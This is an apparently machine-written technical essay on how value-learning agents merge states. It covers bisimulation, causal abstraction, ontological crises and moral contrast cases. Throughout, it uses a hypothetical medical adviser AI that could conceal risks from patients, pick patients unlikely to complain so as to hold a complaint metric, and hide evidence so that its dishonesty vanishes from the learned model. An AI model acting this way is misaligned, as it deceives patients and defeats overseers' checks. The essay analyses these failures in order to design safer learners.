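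In all these tests, agents score higher for ignoring things like moving backgrounds, which we already know don't matter. The experimenters also supply a reward and treat it as correct. A method could get a perfect score on these tests and still merge the adviser's two operations.

### The reward decides what counts as relevant

The splitting algorithm never merges classes, so any distinction it makes early remains in the final partition. It first separates states by reward, then adds whatever distinctions the learner needs to predict those first classes. If the reward doesn't depend on manipulation, the partition won't distinguish it either, except where manipulation helps to predict something else. The bound on values doesn't protect against this, because when the reward treats honest and dishonest operations equally, the bound correctly guarantees that they have equal value.

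Dean and Givan's algorithm can start from any partition, so designers could begin by separating honest cases from dishonest ones, and the algorithm would keep them separate. But then the designers have decided for the learner that this difference matters, which is the same problem Savage's requirement had.

The problem is worst for a learner that doesn't yet have a reward. If every state has the same reward, all states are bisimilar, so the coarsest partition puts them in one class. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that bisimulation methods may work poorly in practice when rewards are rare or unavailable.

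*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) shows that what an encoding preserves depends on the reward. The learned encoding was sensitive to both coordinates of the agent's position, x and y, when the reward depended on both, but much less sensitive to y when the reward depended only on x. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoding on walking that also worked for standing and running, but they expect that it would fail at picking up objects, because a reward for walking doesn't train the network to represent objects.

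Changing the reward after states have been merged may therefore not teach the adviser to tell them apart. Suppose the adviser has already merged the two operations when reviewers begin to score honest ones 10 and dishonest ones 5. If half the records are of each kind, it will learn a score of 7.5 for "operation". More reviews will only make that estimate more precise. To learn separate scores, the adviser has to rebuild its classes from the detailed records.

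One way to avoid this problem is to choose the classes without using the reward. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to open door A. A partition based on that reward leaves out door B, so the robot can't use it to open door B. The paper proposes keeping every variable the agent can control. For the adviser, this would keep whether it discloses the risk, but it would also keep the typeface of the leaflet. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also drops the reward and compares states by how they change. Both methods are closer to merging states by their effects, which raises separate problems.

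### When the learner is unsure about the reward

A value learner usually has several hypotheses about the reward, and it may be tempted to average them and merge states with the same average. Suppose a scan reveals a risk that nobody can treat. Some patients want to know about such things and others would much rather not. The learner has no idea which kind of patient this is:

| | She wants to know | She would rather not know | Average |
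|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Don't tell her | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Bisimulation merges the two results if they have the same average reward and lead to the same later states. The learner then has one outcome worth 0.5 for either kind of patient, so it calculates that asking the patient would gain nothing, although asking would raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

Comparing the whole range of possible rewards, as Freed and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because both results give 1 or 0 with equal probability. What distinguishes them is that each is good exactly when the other is bad. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of metrics that average a state's reward over the actions an agent might take, since the average hides how the rewards differ from action to action. Its remedy is to measure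 the differences first and average them afterwards. Doing the same over hypotheses gives

½ |1 − 0| + ½ |0 − 1| = 1

whereas the difference between the averages is 0.

Exact ties may be rare, but a learner that merges nearby states can also merge near ties. If the learner is 52 percent sure that the patient wants to know, the averages are 0.52 and 0.48. With the same weights as before, the two results are only 0.004 apart. The medical adviser has the same problem if it gives a 1 percent probability to the view that a concealed operation is worth 5 and 99 percent to the view that it is worth 10. The average is 9.95, which puts the honest and dishonest operations 0.0005 apart, close enough to merge even under the strict limit calculated earlier.

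Merging states because their average reward is equal does no harm if the learner will never find out more about the reward. A learner that plans over its own beliefs as well as the state of the world could treat the two results as equal until the patient answers, and then separate them. But a learner that may find out more should not merge them permanently based on its current beliefs.

### Keeping every split that some hypothesis needs

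A safer learner keeps two states apart if they differ under any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. It can replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each hypothesis, and run the splitting algorithm on the lists. An honest operation then has the list (10, 10) and a dishonest one (10, 5), so they separate at the first step, however improbable the second hypothesis is. Finding a partition for each hypothesis separately and then combining them can miss differences, because two states can have the same chance of leading to honesty and the same chance of leading to an operation, yet differ in their chance of leading to both.

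Walsh and colleagues use a version of this rule to transfer what an agent learns from old tasks to new ones. They keep every feature that matters in at least one old task. They prove that, with enough old tasks, the best policy on the merged states of a new task is also best in the full version of that task, for all but the loosest of the five types of merging. With few old tasks, or an unusual new one, the agent may lack a feature it needs.

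The number of classes the learner needs depends on how the hypotheses disagree. If a thousand hypotheses give different weights to the same five yes-or-no features, 32 classes are enough for all of them, apart from any extra splits needed for prediction. But if each hypothesis gives weight to a different yes-or-no feature, ten hypotheses need 1,024 classes and twenty need about a million, so the learner would hardly merge anything.

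*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* offers a less demanding alternative, using abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks. If we treat each hypothesis about the reward as a task, the learner could avoid many splits that only improbable hypotheses need. But an improbable hypothesis can still matter a great deal, for example if concealing a risk is a very serious wrong under that hypothesis. Before dropping a split to save effort, a learner should probably consider how much it would lose if the hypothesis that needs the split were true, as well as how likely that hypothesis is.

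Keeping every split protects only distinctions that appear in some hypothesis. If all the hypotheses are about recovery times and costs, honest and dishonest operations will have identical reward lists. The learner can partly guard against this by merging states only when it calculates and keeping the full records in storage, which takes far fewer resources than planning with every detail. If reviewers first raise concealment in the second year, the learner can then split the first year's cases, provided somebody wrote down what each patient was told.

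## Merging states that have the same effects

A learner can also merge states based on what they lead to, ignoring reward. If nothing that happens later depends on which of two states occurred, the learner can treat them as one. Bisimulation also compares what states lead to, but it first separates states that differ in reward. Causal abstraction starts from a detailed causal model and looks for a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions.

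A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and from background factors the model doesn't explain. In the medical adviser's case, one equation calculates the patient's decision from whether the adviser told her about the risk and what type of patient she is. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If we force the adviser to conceal the risk, for example, the patient's equation stays the same and now gives a 0.9 probability that she agrees. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates the difference between intervening and observing with a barometer, which predicts the weather well even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

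### Intervening before and after merging

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a condition for a coarse model to agree with a detailed one. Let τ map each detailed state to a coarse state, and let ω map each detailed intervention to a coarse intervention. Then for every intervention i that the detailed model allows,

τ(P under i) = Q under ω(i)

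Here P gives the probabilities of detailed states and Q the probabilities of coarse ones. Intervening and then merging states (left) must give the same probabilities as merging first and then intervening (right).

Temperature and pressure are the standard example of merging states successfully. A litre of gas contains about 10^22 particles. To predict what happens when we heat it, we could calculate the new motion of every particle and then work out the temperature and pressure, or we could reason about temperature and pressure from the start. Both methods give the same answer, so we can ignore the individual particles.

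Whether we can merge states depends on which interventions we allow. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters belong to three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. If the only interventions are to run or cancel advertisements, a model with three group totals works as well as one with 99 separate votes. But if we can also make voter 3 vote yes, it isn't clear which intervention on the totals would correspond to that.

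Beckers and Halpern think the original condition is too weak. It counts two unrelated models as exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible setting of its background factors and allows no intervention except doing nothing. They therefore require the condition to hold for every probability distribution over the background factors, and they derive the map between interventions from the map between states instead of letting the modeller choose both. In their strictest version, constructive abstraction, the modeller sorts the detailed variables into groups, possibly leaving some out, and calculates each coarse variable from one group.

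Some useless partitions still meet the condition. Keeping every state separate meets it because the coarse model is then the same as the detailed one. Merging all states into one also meets it, since a model with only one state can't make a wrong prediction. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the transformations that meet the condition. A learner therefore has to decide which later events its coarse model must predict before the condition is much help in choosing what to merge.

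### Setting total cholesterol

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but studies that put patients on diets to change it disagreed about whether raising it increased or reduced heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to merging LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, into one total, when different diets change the two in different proportions.

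Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a version with made-up probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If we set total cholesterol to medium, the probability of heart disease becomes either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how we do it. "Set cholesterol to 200" has the same problem, because the 200 could be mostly HDL or mostly LDL. No coarse model can satisfy the consistency condition here, because two detailed interventions correspond to the same coarse intervention but have different results.

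Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer what medium cholesterol does. We could give the whole range of results, average them using our beliefs about how someone would make the change, or say that we can't tell. The fourth, which they call misleading, is to give one possible result without mentioning the others. A randomized trial would do this, because it would measure the effect of whatever mixture its treatment produced, and nothing in the data would show that another treatment producing the same total cholesterol might have the opposite effect.

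Spirtes and Scheines then change the probabilities of heart disease to 0.1 for low total cholesterol, 0.3 for medium and 0.8 for high, whichever kind makes up the total. Now the merge does no harm if we care only about heart disease. But it is still wrong for another disease in their model, which depends only on HDL. That disease has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, so setting total cholesterol to medium still has no definite effect on it.

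"The patient agreed" also merges two different states, informed and uninformed agreement. Suppose that 5 percent of patients who knew about the risk later complain about their treatment, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. The effect of "get the patient to agree" on complaints then depends on which kind of agreement the patient gives, so the learner has to split the two. If its model contains only the operation and the patient's physical recovery, and both kinds of patient recover equally well, the learner can keep them merged.

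Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, show how to keep a merge that fails the test. They treat the coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed ones. In their example, one cheap insurance plan has a 90 percent chance of paying a claim and another has a 10 percent chance. One company mostly sells the better plan and another mostly sells the worse one. A cheap plan therefore has a 74 percent chance of paying a claim if it comes from the first company and a 26 percent chance if it comes from the second.

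This is a sensible way to simplify a model if the mixture stays the same, but an adviser that chooses its own actions can change the mixture. Such a change misled the learner whose records came only from honest clinics. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining an intervention on a group of variables as one that sets every variable in it. An intervention on cholesterol must then specify HDL and LDL separately, so the merge no longer simplifies the model.

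### Learning which differences have effects

So far the model has come ready-made. Chalupka and colleagues developed causal feature learning to find the classes from data. They start with detailed causes, such as images made of pixels, and a target behaviour T, such as whether somebody packs an umbrella. They then define two partitions of the images:

- The observational partition merges two images if T is equally probable when we see either of them.
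- The causal partition merges two images if T is equally probable when we change an existing image into either of them, leaving the rest of the world alone.

In their main example, a hidden factor puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes T more likely. A second hidden factor adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes T more likely. Both bars help predict T, so the observational partition usually has four classes, one for each combination of bars. But drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't affect T, so the causal partition has only two classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

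Finding the causal partition by brute force would take an experiment on every possible image, and there are about 10^30 black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Chalupka and colleagues prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, for almost all probability distributions that produce a given observational partition, the causal partition may merge classes of the observational partition but never splits one. A learner can therefore sort images by what they predict, do one experiment for each class, and merge the classes with the same effect. In the example with the bars, this takes four experiments.

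They tested this on simulated images of bars. They trained a small neural network to learn the causal classes, then used it to find the smallest change to an image that should switch the behaviour on or off. At first, nearly 40 percent of these changes failed. After 20 rounds of feedback, about 6 percent failed, and the network had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem so that a learner can group effects as well as causes.

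With medical records, we could use complaints as the target. Suppose considerate doctors both disclose risks and sit down while they talk. Patients of doctors who sit down complain less, so the observational partition separates sitting from standing. An experiment would show that sitting down makes no difference by itself, and the learner would merge the two classes. But the learner would also have to test what happens when doctors conceal the risk, and no hospital should let it deceive patients to find out.

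The theorem's "almost all" is also less reassuring here than it was for images. Suppose doctors conceal risks only from patients who hardly ever complain. The complaint rate after concealment might then be 5 percent, the same as after disclosure, even though concealing risks from other patients would produce far more complaints. The observational partition would merge the two kinds of consultation, and a learner doing one experiment per class would never separate them. The theorem treats such an exact match as a coincidence with probability zero, but an adviser under pressure to keep complaints at 5 percent would have a reason to conceal risks only from patients who won't complain, which would make the match quite likely.

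Chalupka and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Finding good coarse variables is harder without such guidance, and *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes learning them from detailed data as a key open challenge. Its method starts with some of the coarse variables, such as a treatment and an outcome, and finds the others that the coarse model needs. It assumes that effects are linear and that the learner already knows which detailed variables affect which others.

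Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, show how to find coarse variables without being given any in advance, whereas most earlier methods needed information about both the detailed model and the coarse one. They assume that the detailed variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. For example, the length of a leaflet, the time a doctor spends explaining it and the language it uses might all influence complaints by changing how well the patient understands the risk. To identify each factor, they also assume that it has some "anchors", detailed variables that influence only that factor or respond only to it. A patient's score in a quiz about the risk might be an anchor for understanding. Under these assumptions, they prove that the factors form a valid causal abstraction and that a learner can recover them up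 to simple relabelling. They checked the theory on simulated systems with known answers and applied the method to a neural network that does arithmetic.

*QCC-WM* (2026) applies similar ideas to video. It groups the states of a visual scene by how they change after an action, then uses the groups to predict what will happen next. Such methods could help a learner notice that patients' understanding has effects of its own. But they would find the factors behind parking problems and lost luggage just as readily, and wouldn't show which of those factors people care about.

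### Concealment that nobody discovers

These methods cannot detect wrongs that have no later effects. Suppose that half of the patients who agreed without knowing the risk find out about it afterwards, and 55 percent of those complain. The other half complain at the usual rate of 5 percent, which gives the overall figure of 30 percent. If the adviser gets better at hiding what it did, so that no patient finds out, the complaint rate falls to 5 percent, the same as for honest consultations, and the learner merges uninformed agreement with informed agreement.

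The merge is correct by the method's own standard. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can drop any variable that doesn't affect other variables, and that the smaller model still correctly predicts the effects of every intervention on the remaining variables. As with bisimulation, a model of what happens after the operation can leave out a concealment that nobody discovers. An adviser could therefore remove the distinction between honest and dishonest operations by hiding the evidence of its dishonesty, which is the opposite of what we want.

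Even if concealment always leaves some physical trace, perhaps in the adviser's logs, the model would preserve the distinction only if it counted every trace as an effect. The learner would then have to keep almost all states separate, unless its designers told it which traces matter.

Choosing a different target may work better. Chalupka and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the target was a person's answer to whether an image contained a 7. A learner could likewise use a reviewer's verdict on a complete record of the consultation. The record would show the concealment even if the patient never learned of it, so the reviewer could take it into account. The learner could also experiment by editing records, without deceiving any patients. But it would then merge histories by their effects on the reviewer, so the results would depend entirely on whether the reviewer's verdicts were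 good and the record was complete.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers also use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network's internal activity matches the steps of a simpler algorithm. This could be a way to check a value learner. If the medical adviser runs on a neural network, we could test whether the network distinguishes honest operations from dishonest ones by writing down an algorithm that has a variable for disclosure and looking for that variable in the network.

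Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that such a match may mean nothing. To look for a variable, researchers use an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into a new set of coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible map, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

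- The possible inputs form a countable set, as pieces of text do.
- Every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

These conditions are not very demanding. The result resembles the emptiness problem, in which free redescription makes any choices consistent.

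In one experiment, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether the models carry out the first step, the experimenters ran a model on one sentence, replaced the relevant part of its activity with activity from another sentence, and checked whether the answer changed as it would under the algorithm.

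With a sufficiently complex map, the networks' answers matched the algorithm's 100 percent of the time, even when the networks were untrained and had random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the experimenters could still align the algorithm with them. The largest began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map produced a near-perfect match at every stage of training. Linear maps produced a near-perfect match only once that model had finished training. In another test, on small networks that compared pairs of numbers, complex maps achieved over 80 percent accuracy even when the networks had random weights.

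The map itself can compute what we attribute to the network, so if we looked hard enough for a disclosure variable, we could find one even in an adviser that ignores disclosure. Sutter and colleagues found a useful warning sign when a map performed poorly on sentences with names it had not seen during training. The maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a test has to differ from the training examples in the right way. For the adviser, that might mean fitting the map on heart operations and testing it on eye operations.

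Restricting the search to linear maps prevents the general result, but it requires assuming that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps connect unrelated features of a network in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

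### When the model of the world changes

Even a good partition belongs to a particular model of the world, and a learner may later replace that model. If an agent's goal refers to states or objects in the old model, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan to achieve it until it finds a translation. Soares's diamond-making system had this problem when it adopted nuclear physics and could no longer identify carbon atoms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an "ontological crisis" and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises.

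To apply the consistency condition, the learner can look for a map g from new states to old ones such that acting in the new model and then translating gives nearly the same result as translating first and then acting in the old model. It can then value each new state s at U(g(s)), the value it gave the corresponding old state.

Suppose the adviser's old model records only whether it told the patient about the risk. Patients agree 60 percent of the time if told and 90 percent if not. Its new model also represents what patients understand. Patients who hear about the risk only in technical jargon agree 88 percent of the time, so a map that matches effects would count them as not told, which seems right. But suppose the adviser conceals the risk from patients who have read a false and frightening rumour about the hospital, and they agree 60 percent of the time. The same map would count them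 as told. It gets the first case right only because those patients' failure to understand the risk affects how often they agree.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is certain to exist. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what we observe but that we don't observe directly. It is natural if it meets two conditions with respect to some parts of the world:

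- Once we know the latent, one part tells us nothing more about the others.
- We can work out the latent from any one of the parts.

For example, suppose we flip a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. If we know how biased the coin is, the morning's flips don't help us predict the afternoon's. We can also estimate the bias quite accurately from either set of flips, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. If we flip the coin only once in each session, the first condition still holds but the second fails, because we learn very little about the bias from one flip.

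Wentworth and Lorell prove that, when two agents make the same predictions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's latent has a translation in the other's model. The guarantee can also cover a change of theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then a natural latent in the old theory still has a counterpart in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

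An openly disclosed risk may come close to meeting the conditions. The patient remembers the conversation, the consent form mentions the risk, and the nurse's notes record the patient's questions. We could learn from any one of these that the adviser disclosed the risk, and the disclosure explains why all three agree. A learner that defined disclosure by what such traces have in common could reasonably expect to find it again in a better model. But if the adviser conceals the risk and falsifies the form, we can't work out what happened from the form alone. The second condition then fails, so the better model is no longer guaranteed to have a counterpart for the old distinction.

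## How contrast cases and examples show which differences count

A learner that models later effects can miss a concealment that nobody discovers, so it needs other evidence that concealment matters. Moral philosophers often look for such evidence in a contrast pair, two cases that are meant to differ in only one feature. If our judgement changes between the cases, the feature matters. Some philosophers also conclude that the feature doesn't matter if our judgement stays the same, which is a riskier inference.

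### Two drowned cousins

The best-known pair of contrast cases comes from Rachels (1975), *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors may stop extraordinary treatment and let a dying patient die. Rachels suspected that people accept this distinction because they think killing is worse than letting die, and he wrote two cases to test that belief.

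Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way from his own cousin's death and enters the bathroom with the same plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones's plea that he only let the boy die would have some weight, but Rachels thinks it has none. He concludes that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, so a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

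Rachels also explains why killing seems worse than letting die. Most of the killings we hear about are murders, while those we hear of who let someone die are usually doctors acting humanely. So we attribute to killing itself the badness that comes from the murderers' motives. Rachels's pair of cases separates the act from the motive by making both men greedy.

### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to generalizing from one pair of cases to all others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argues that this inference relies on the assumption that if a feature matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases where only that feature varies. That would follow if each feature added or subtracted its own amount and an act's moral status were the total. But Kagan asks why we should add the amounts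 rather than multiply them or combine them in some other way.

Suppose, for example, that an act is as bad as its worst feature. Greed scores 10 for badness, killing 6, letting die 2 and a humane motive 0:

| Motive | Killing | Letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Humane | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If we added the scores together, the greedy acts would score 16 and 12, and the difference would be 4 in both rows. Under the worst-feature rule, the greedy acts score the same because greed is the worst feature of both. Rachels's pair covers only the top row, but his conclusion about doctors concerns the bottom one. So we could agree with Rachels about Smith and Jones and still think that a doctor's lethal injection is worse than stopping treatment.

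The same feature can make one outcome better and another worse. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy. Brown gives a virtuous, happy person a value of 6, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2 and a vicious, happy one 0. Comparing the two virtuous people would suggest that happiness adds 2, and comparing the two vicious people would suggest that it subtracts 2.

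Brown thinks Kagan's target is only a careless kind of addition, which sets the value of "X and Y" equal to the value of X plus the value of Y. This rule is absurd. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so X would have to be worth twice what it is worth, and everything would have a value of zero. The mistake is to count whatever X and Y have in common twice. If we count it only once, Brown shows, we can write any values at all as sums. For the Kantian view, these parts work:

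- not both virtuous and happy: −2
- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and unhappy: 2
- not both vicious and happy: 4

The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, and 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other totals are also correct. But this doesn't make the inference valid, because happiness no longer has a value of its own that we could apply to vicious people as well as virtuous ones. We have made the values additive in much the same way that redescription made Maurice's preferences consistent.

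### A pair that gives the opposite verdict

Kagan also points out that killing might seem worse in an equally good pair of cases. Hill offers such a pair in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. In both cases, Jones is about to gas his young cousin for an inheritance when he notices that a separate leak will kill the boy anyway. In one case he lets the leak kill him, and in the other he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill judges the killing to be at least a bit worse. If Rachels's inference were valid for both his pair and Hill's, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die.

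Hill still trusts contrast pairs, but argues that we should discount the intuition about Smith and Jones because luck distorts it. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, two drunk drivers mount the same kerb in the same way, and one of them kills a family who happen to be standing there. People usually think that this driver did something worse, but the difference seems smaller when we emphasise that only luck separates the two. The philosopher Zak Kopeikin wrote a version of Rachels's cases in which coin tosses account for the difference between the two acts. Hill replies that the acts in such cases will seem equally bad whether or not killing is worse, so the cases can't test whether it is.

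One objection to Hill's own pair is that the Jones who repairs the leak seems to want to kill the boy personally, so we may be judging his character instead of his act. Hill answers that this preference is worse only because killing is worse than letting die. That answer seems inadequate, because a man who goes to such trouble to do the killing himself may simply be crueller, and we would think worse of him for that even if the two acts were equally bad.

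### When two cases count as matched

Rachels wanted the cases to be exactly alike apart from one difference, which is probably impossible. Hill suggests two looser definitions. In the first, the cases are as similar as possible given that one involves killing and the other letting die. In the second, every other difference between the cases results from this difference. Malm also allows differences that are irrelevant to the assessment, such as the colour of the victim's hair.

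We need some allowance of this kind, but a learner can apply Malm's only if it already knows that hair colour is irrelevant. This is a milder form of the circularity in Savage's requirement. A learner could start with a few differences that its designers are confident don't matter, and use them to build pairs that test less obvious differences.

If the medical adviser conceals a risk in one consultation but not in another, the patients' beliefs will differ too. The pair still meets Hill's second definition, because the concealment causes the difference in beliefs. But if reviewers judge the two consultations differently, we know only that they care about concealment or about something that comes with it. They might object to the patient's ignorance whatever its cause, and would then object just as much if a leaflet describing the risk had been lost in the post.

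### Reasons that depend on context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature may be a reason for an act in one context, and no reason or a reason against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. Its humour is normally a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. A receptive audience enables the humour to be a reason, and a gloomy mood may strengthen that reason. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, discusses lying, which is normally a reason against saying something but may be a reason for saying it in a game of bluff.

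Atomists reply that we have described the reason too briefly. If the full reason is "the remark is funny, inoffensive and made to people who will enjoy it", perhaps it always counts in favour of making the remark. But the more we put into a reason, the less often the same reason recurs. Splitting outcomes too finely causes the same problem.

Other critics accept that reasons vary with context, but only within limits. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) distinguishes strong holism, under which no reason is the same in every context, from a weak version that allows exceptions. It is hard to deny, for example, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Holism is also compatible with general rules. If only a finite number of circumstances can cancel or enable a reason, and they do so in regular ways, we can write them into the rule.

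These replies still allow a more modest use of contrast pairs. If our judgement changes, the feature matters in that setting, and so it sometimes matters. The feature may still matter elsewhere even if our judgement stays the same. On Dancy's idea of a default, pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, so we can expect it to be bad in a new case until we find such an explanation.

The number of pairs a learner needs depends on how much a feature's effect can vary. Pettit's rule required 20 questions for 20 yes-or-no features, if each feature mattered either everywhere or nowhere. If a feature's effect can depend on any combination of the other 19, a complete test of that feature takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 pairs. But if only one circumstance at a time can cancel or enable the effect, 20 pairs are enough: one in an ordinary setting and one with each of the other 19 features changed.

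### Working out what a rule covers

People usually learn rules from examples that don't come in matched pairs. A parent tells a child off for a few things, and the child has to work out what else the rule forbids. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people do this with the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain word learning. If a narrow rule and a wide rule both fit the examples, the principle favors the narrow one, because the examples were more probable under it.

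Suppose a child is trying to learn a rule about toys on the stairs. There are four kinds of case:

- putting a toy on the stairs
- throwing a toy onto the stairs
- leaving a toy that is already there
- watching a toy roll onto the stairs without stopping it

A narrow rule forbids the first two, which are things the child does. A wide rule also forbids the last two, which are things the child allows. If each example is a random draw from the cases the rule forbids, the chance of seeing a toy thrown onto the stairs is 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/4 under the wide one. After n examples that all involve putting or throwing, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

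(1/2)ⁿ / (1/4)ⁿ = 2ⁿ

One example favours it by 2 to 1, three by 8 to 1 and five by 32 to 1. But a single telling-off for leaving a toy on the stairs rules it out.

The medical adviser conceals risks by keeping quiet, but a hospital might give it a list of past violations in which staff lied to patients or altered leaflets. Suppose a narrow rule forbids only those two acts, while a wide rule also forbids failing to mention a risk and failing to correct a patient's mistake. If the adviser initially considers both rules equally likely, then after five such examples the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule, which allows silence.

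The adviser would be overconfident if lies were easier to catch. Suppose the hospital is ten times as likely to record a lie or an altered leaflet as a silence. Each of the two active violations then makes up 10/22 of the recorded examples under the wide rule and 1/2 under the narrow rule. Each example favours the narrow rule by only 1.1 to 1, and five favour it by about 1.6 to 1. If someone instead picks cases without regard to the rule and labels each one as allowed or forbidden, an example that both rules forbid favours neither.

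The size principle also favours rules that are far too narrow. If a wide rule forbids 1,000 kinds of case, five different examples favour a rule that forbids only those five kinds over the wide rule by a factor of 200⁵, or 320 billion. People don't draw this conclusion, presumably because they never seriously consider such a rule. The learner's designers would have to exclude it too, or give it a tiny probability from the start. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir use the same kind of inference to explain how people come to accept parochial rules, such as a rule that protects only members of their own group. A learner whose examples all come from one group of patients might similarly conclude that it is allowed to deceive everyone else.

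### Experiments on doing and allowing

People seem very ready to assume that a rule covers only what agents do. Nichols and colleagues found that one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule, which prohibits producing the outcome but not allowing it. In the toy example, one case favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably favoured act-based rules already. If they began by thinking an act-based rule nine times as likely, one example would raise the odds to 18 to 1.

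Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, wanted to know where this expectation comes from. People might be born with it. They might also learn it, because most of the rules they meet are act-based. The second explanation says that people form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like, and apply it to new ones. To test it, Ayars and Nichols ran three studies:

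| Participants first learned | Result |
|---|---|
| Three rules against producing an outcome, or three that also prohibited allowing it | Those who had learned the wider rules were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome |
| One wider rule, or three | Three made participants more likely to expect another |
| Laws against intentional acts, or laws that people can break by accident | Those who had seen the accident laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents |

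Three rules of the same kind could influence a learner more than one. Suppose the learner starts by treating every possible proportion of wide rules as equally likely. After meeting one wide rule, it should give the next rule a 2/3 probability of being wide. After three wide rules, the probability is 4/5, and after three act-based rules it is 1/5.

The studies show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule. They don't rule out an innate bias that experience then adjusts, and Ayars and Nichols say only that people might acquire the bias through experience. Designers could still use this finding. Before teaching an adviser a hospital's rule about disclosure, they could teach it several other rules that forbid allowing harm, such as rules against ignoring an alarm or leaving a spill on the floor. The adviser would then be less likely to assume that the disclosure rule permits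 silence.

Gaps in a set of rules create a similar problem. In *Rational rules*, Nichols also offers a statistical account of how people come to believe in a principle of liberty, under which anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. That principle is reasonable for a guest who has read a list of house rules, but less safe for an adviser that takes whichever route its rules don't forbid.

### A network trained on cases of killing and letting die

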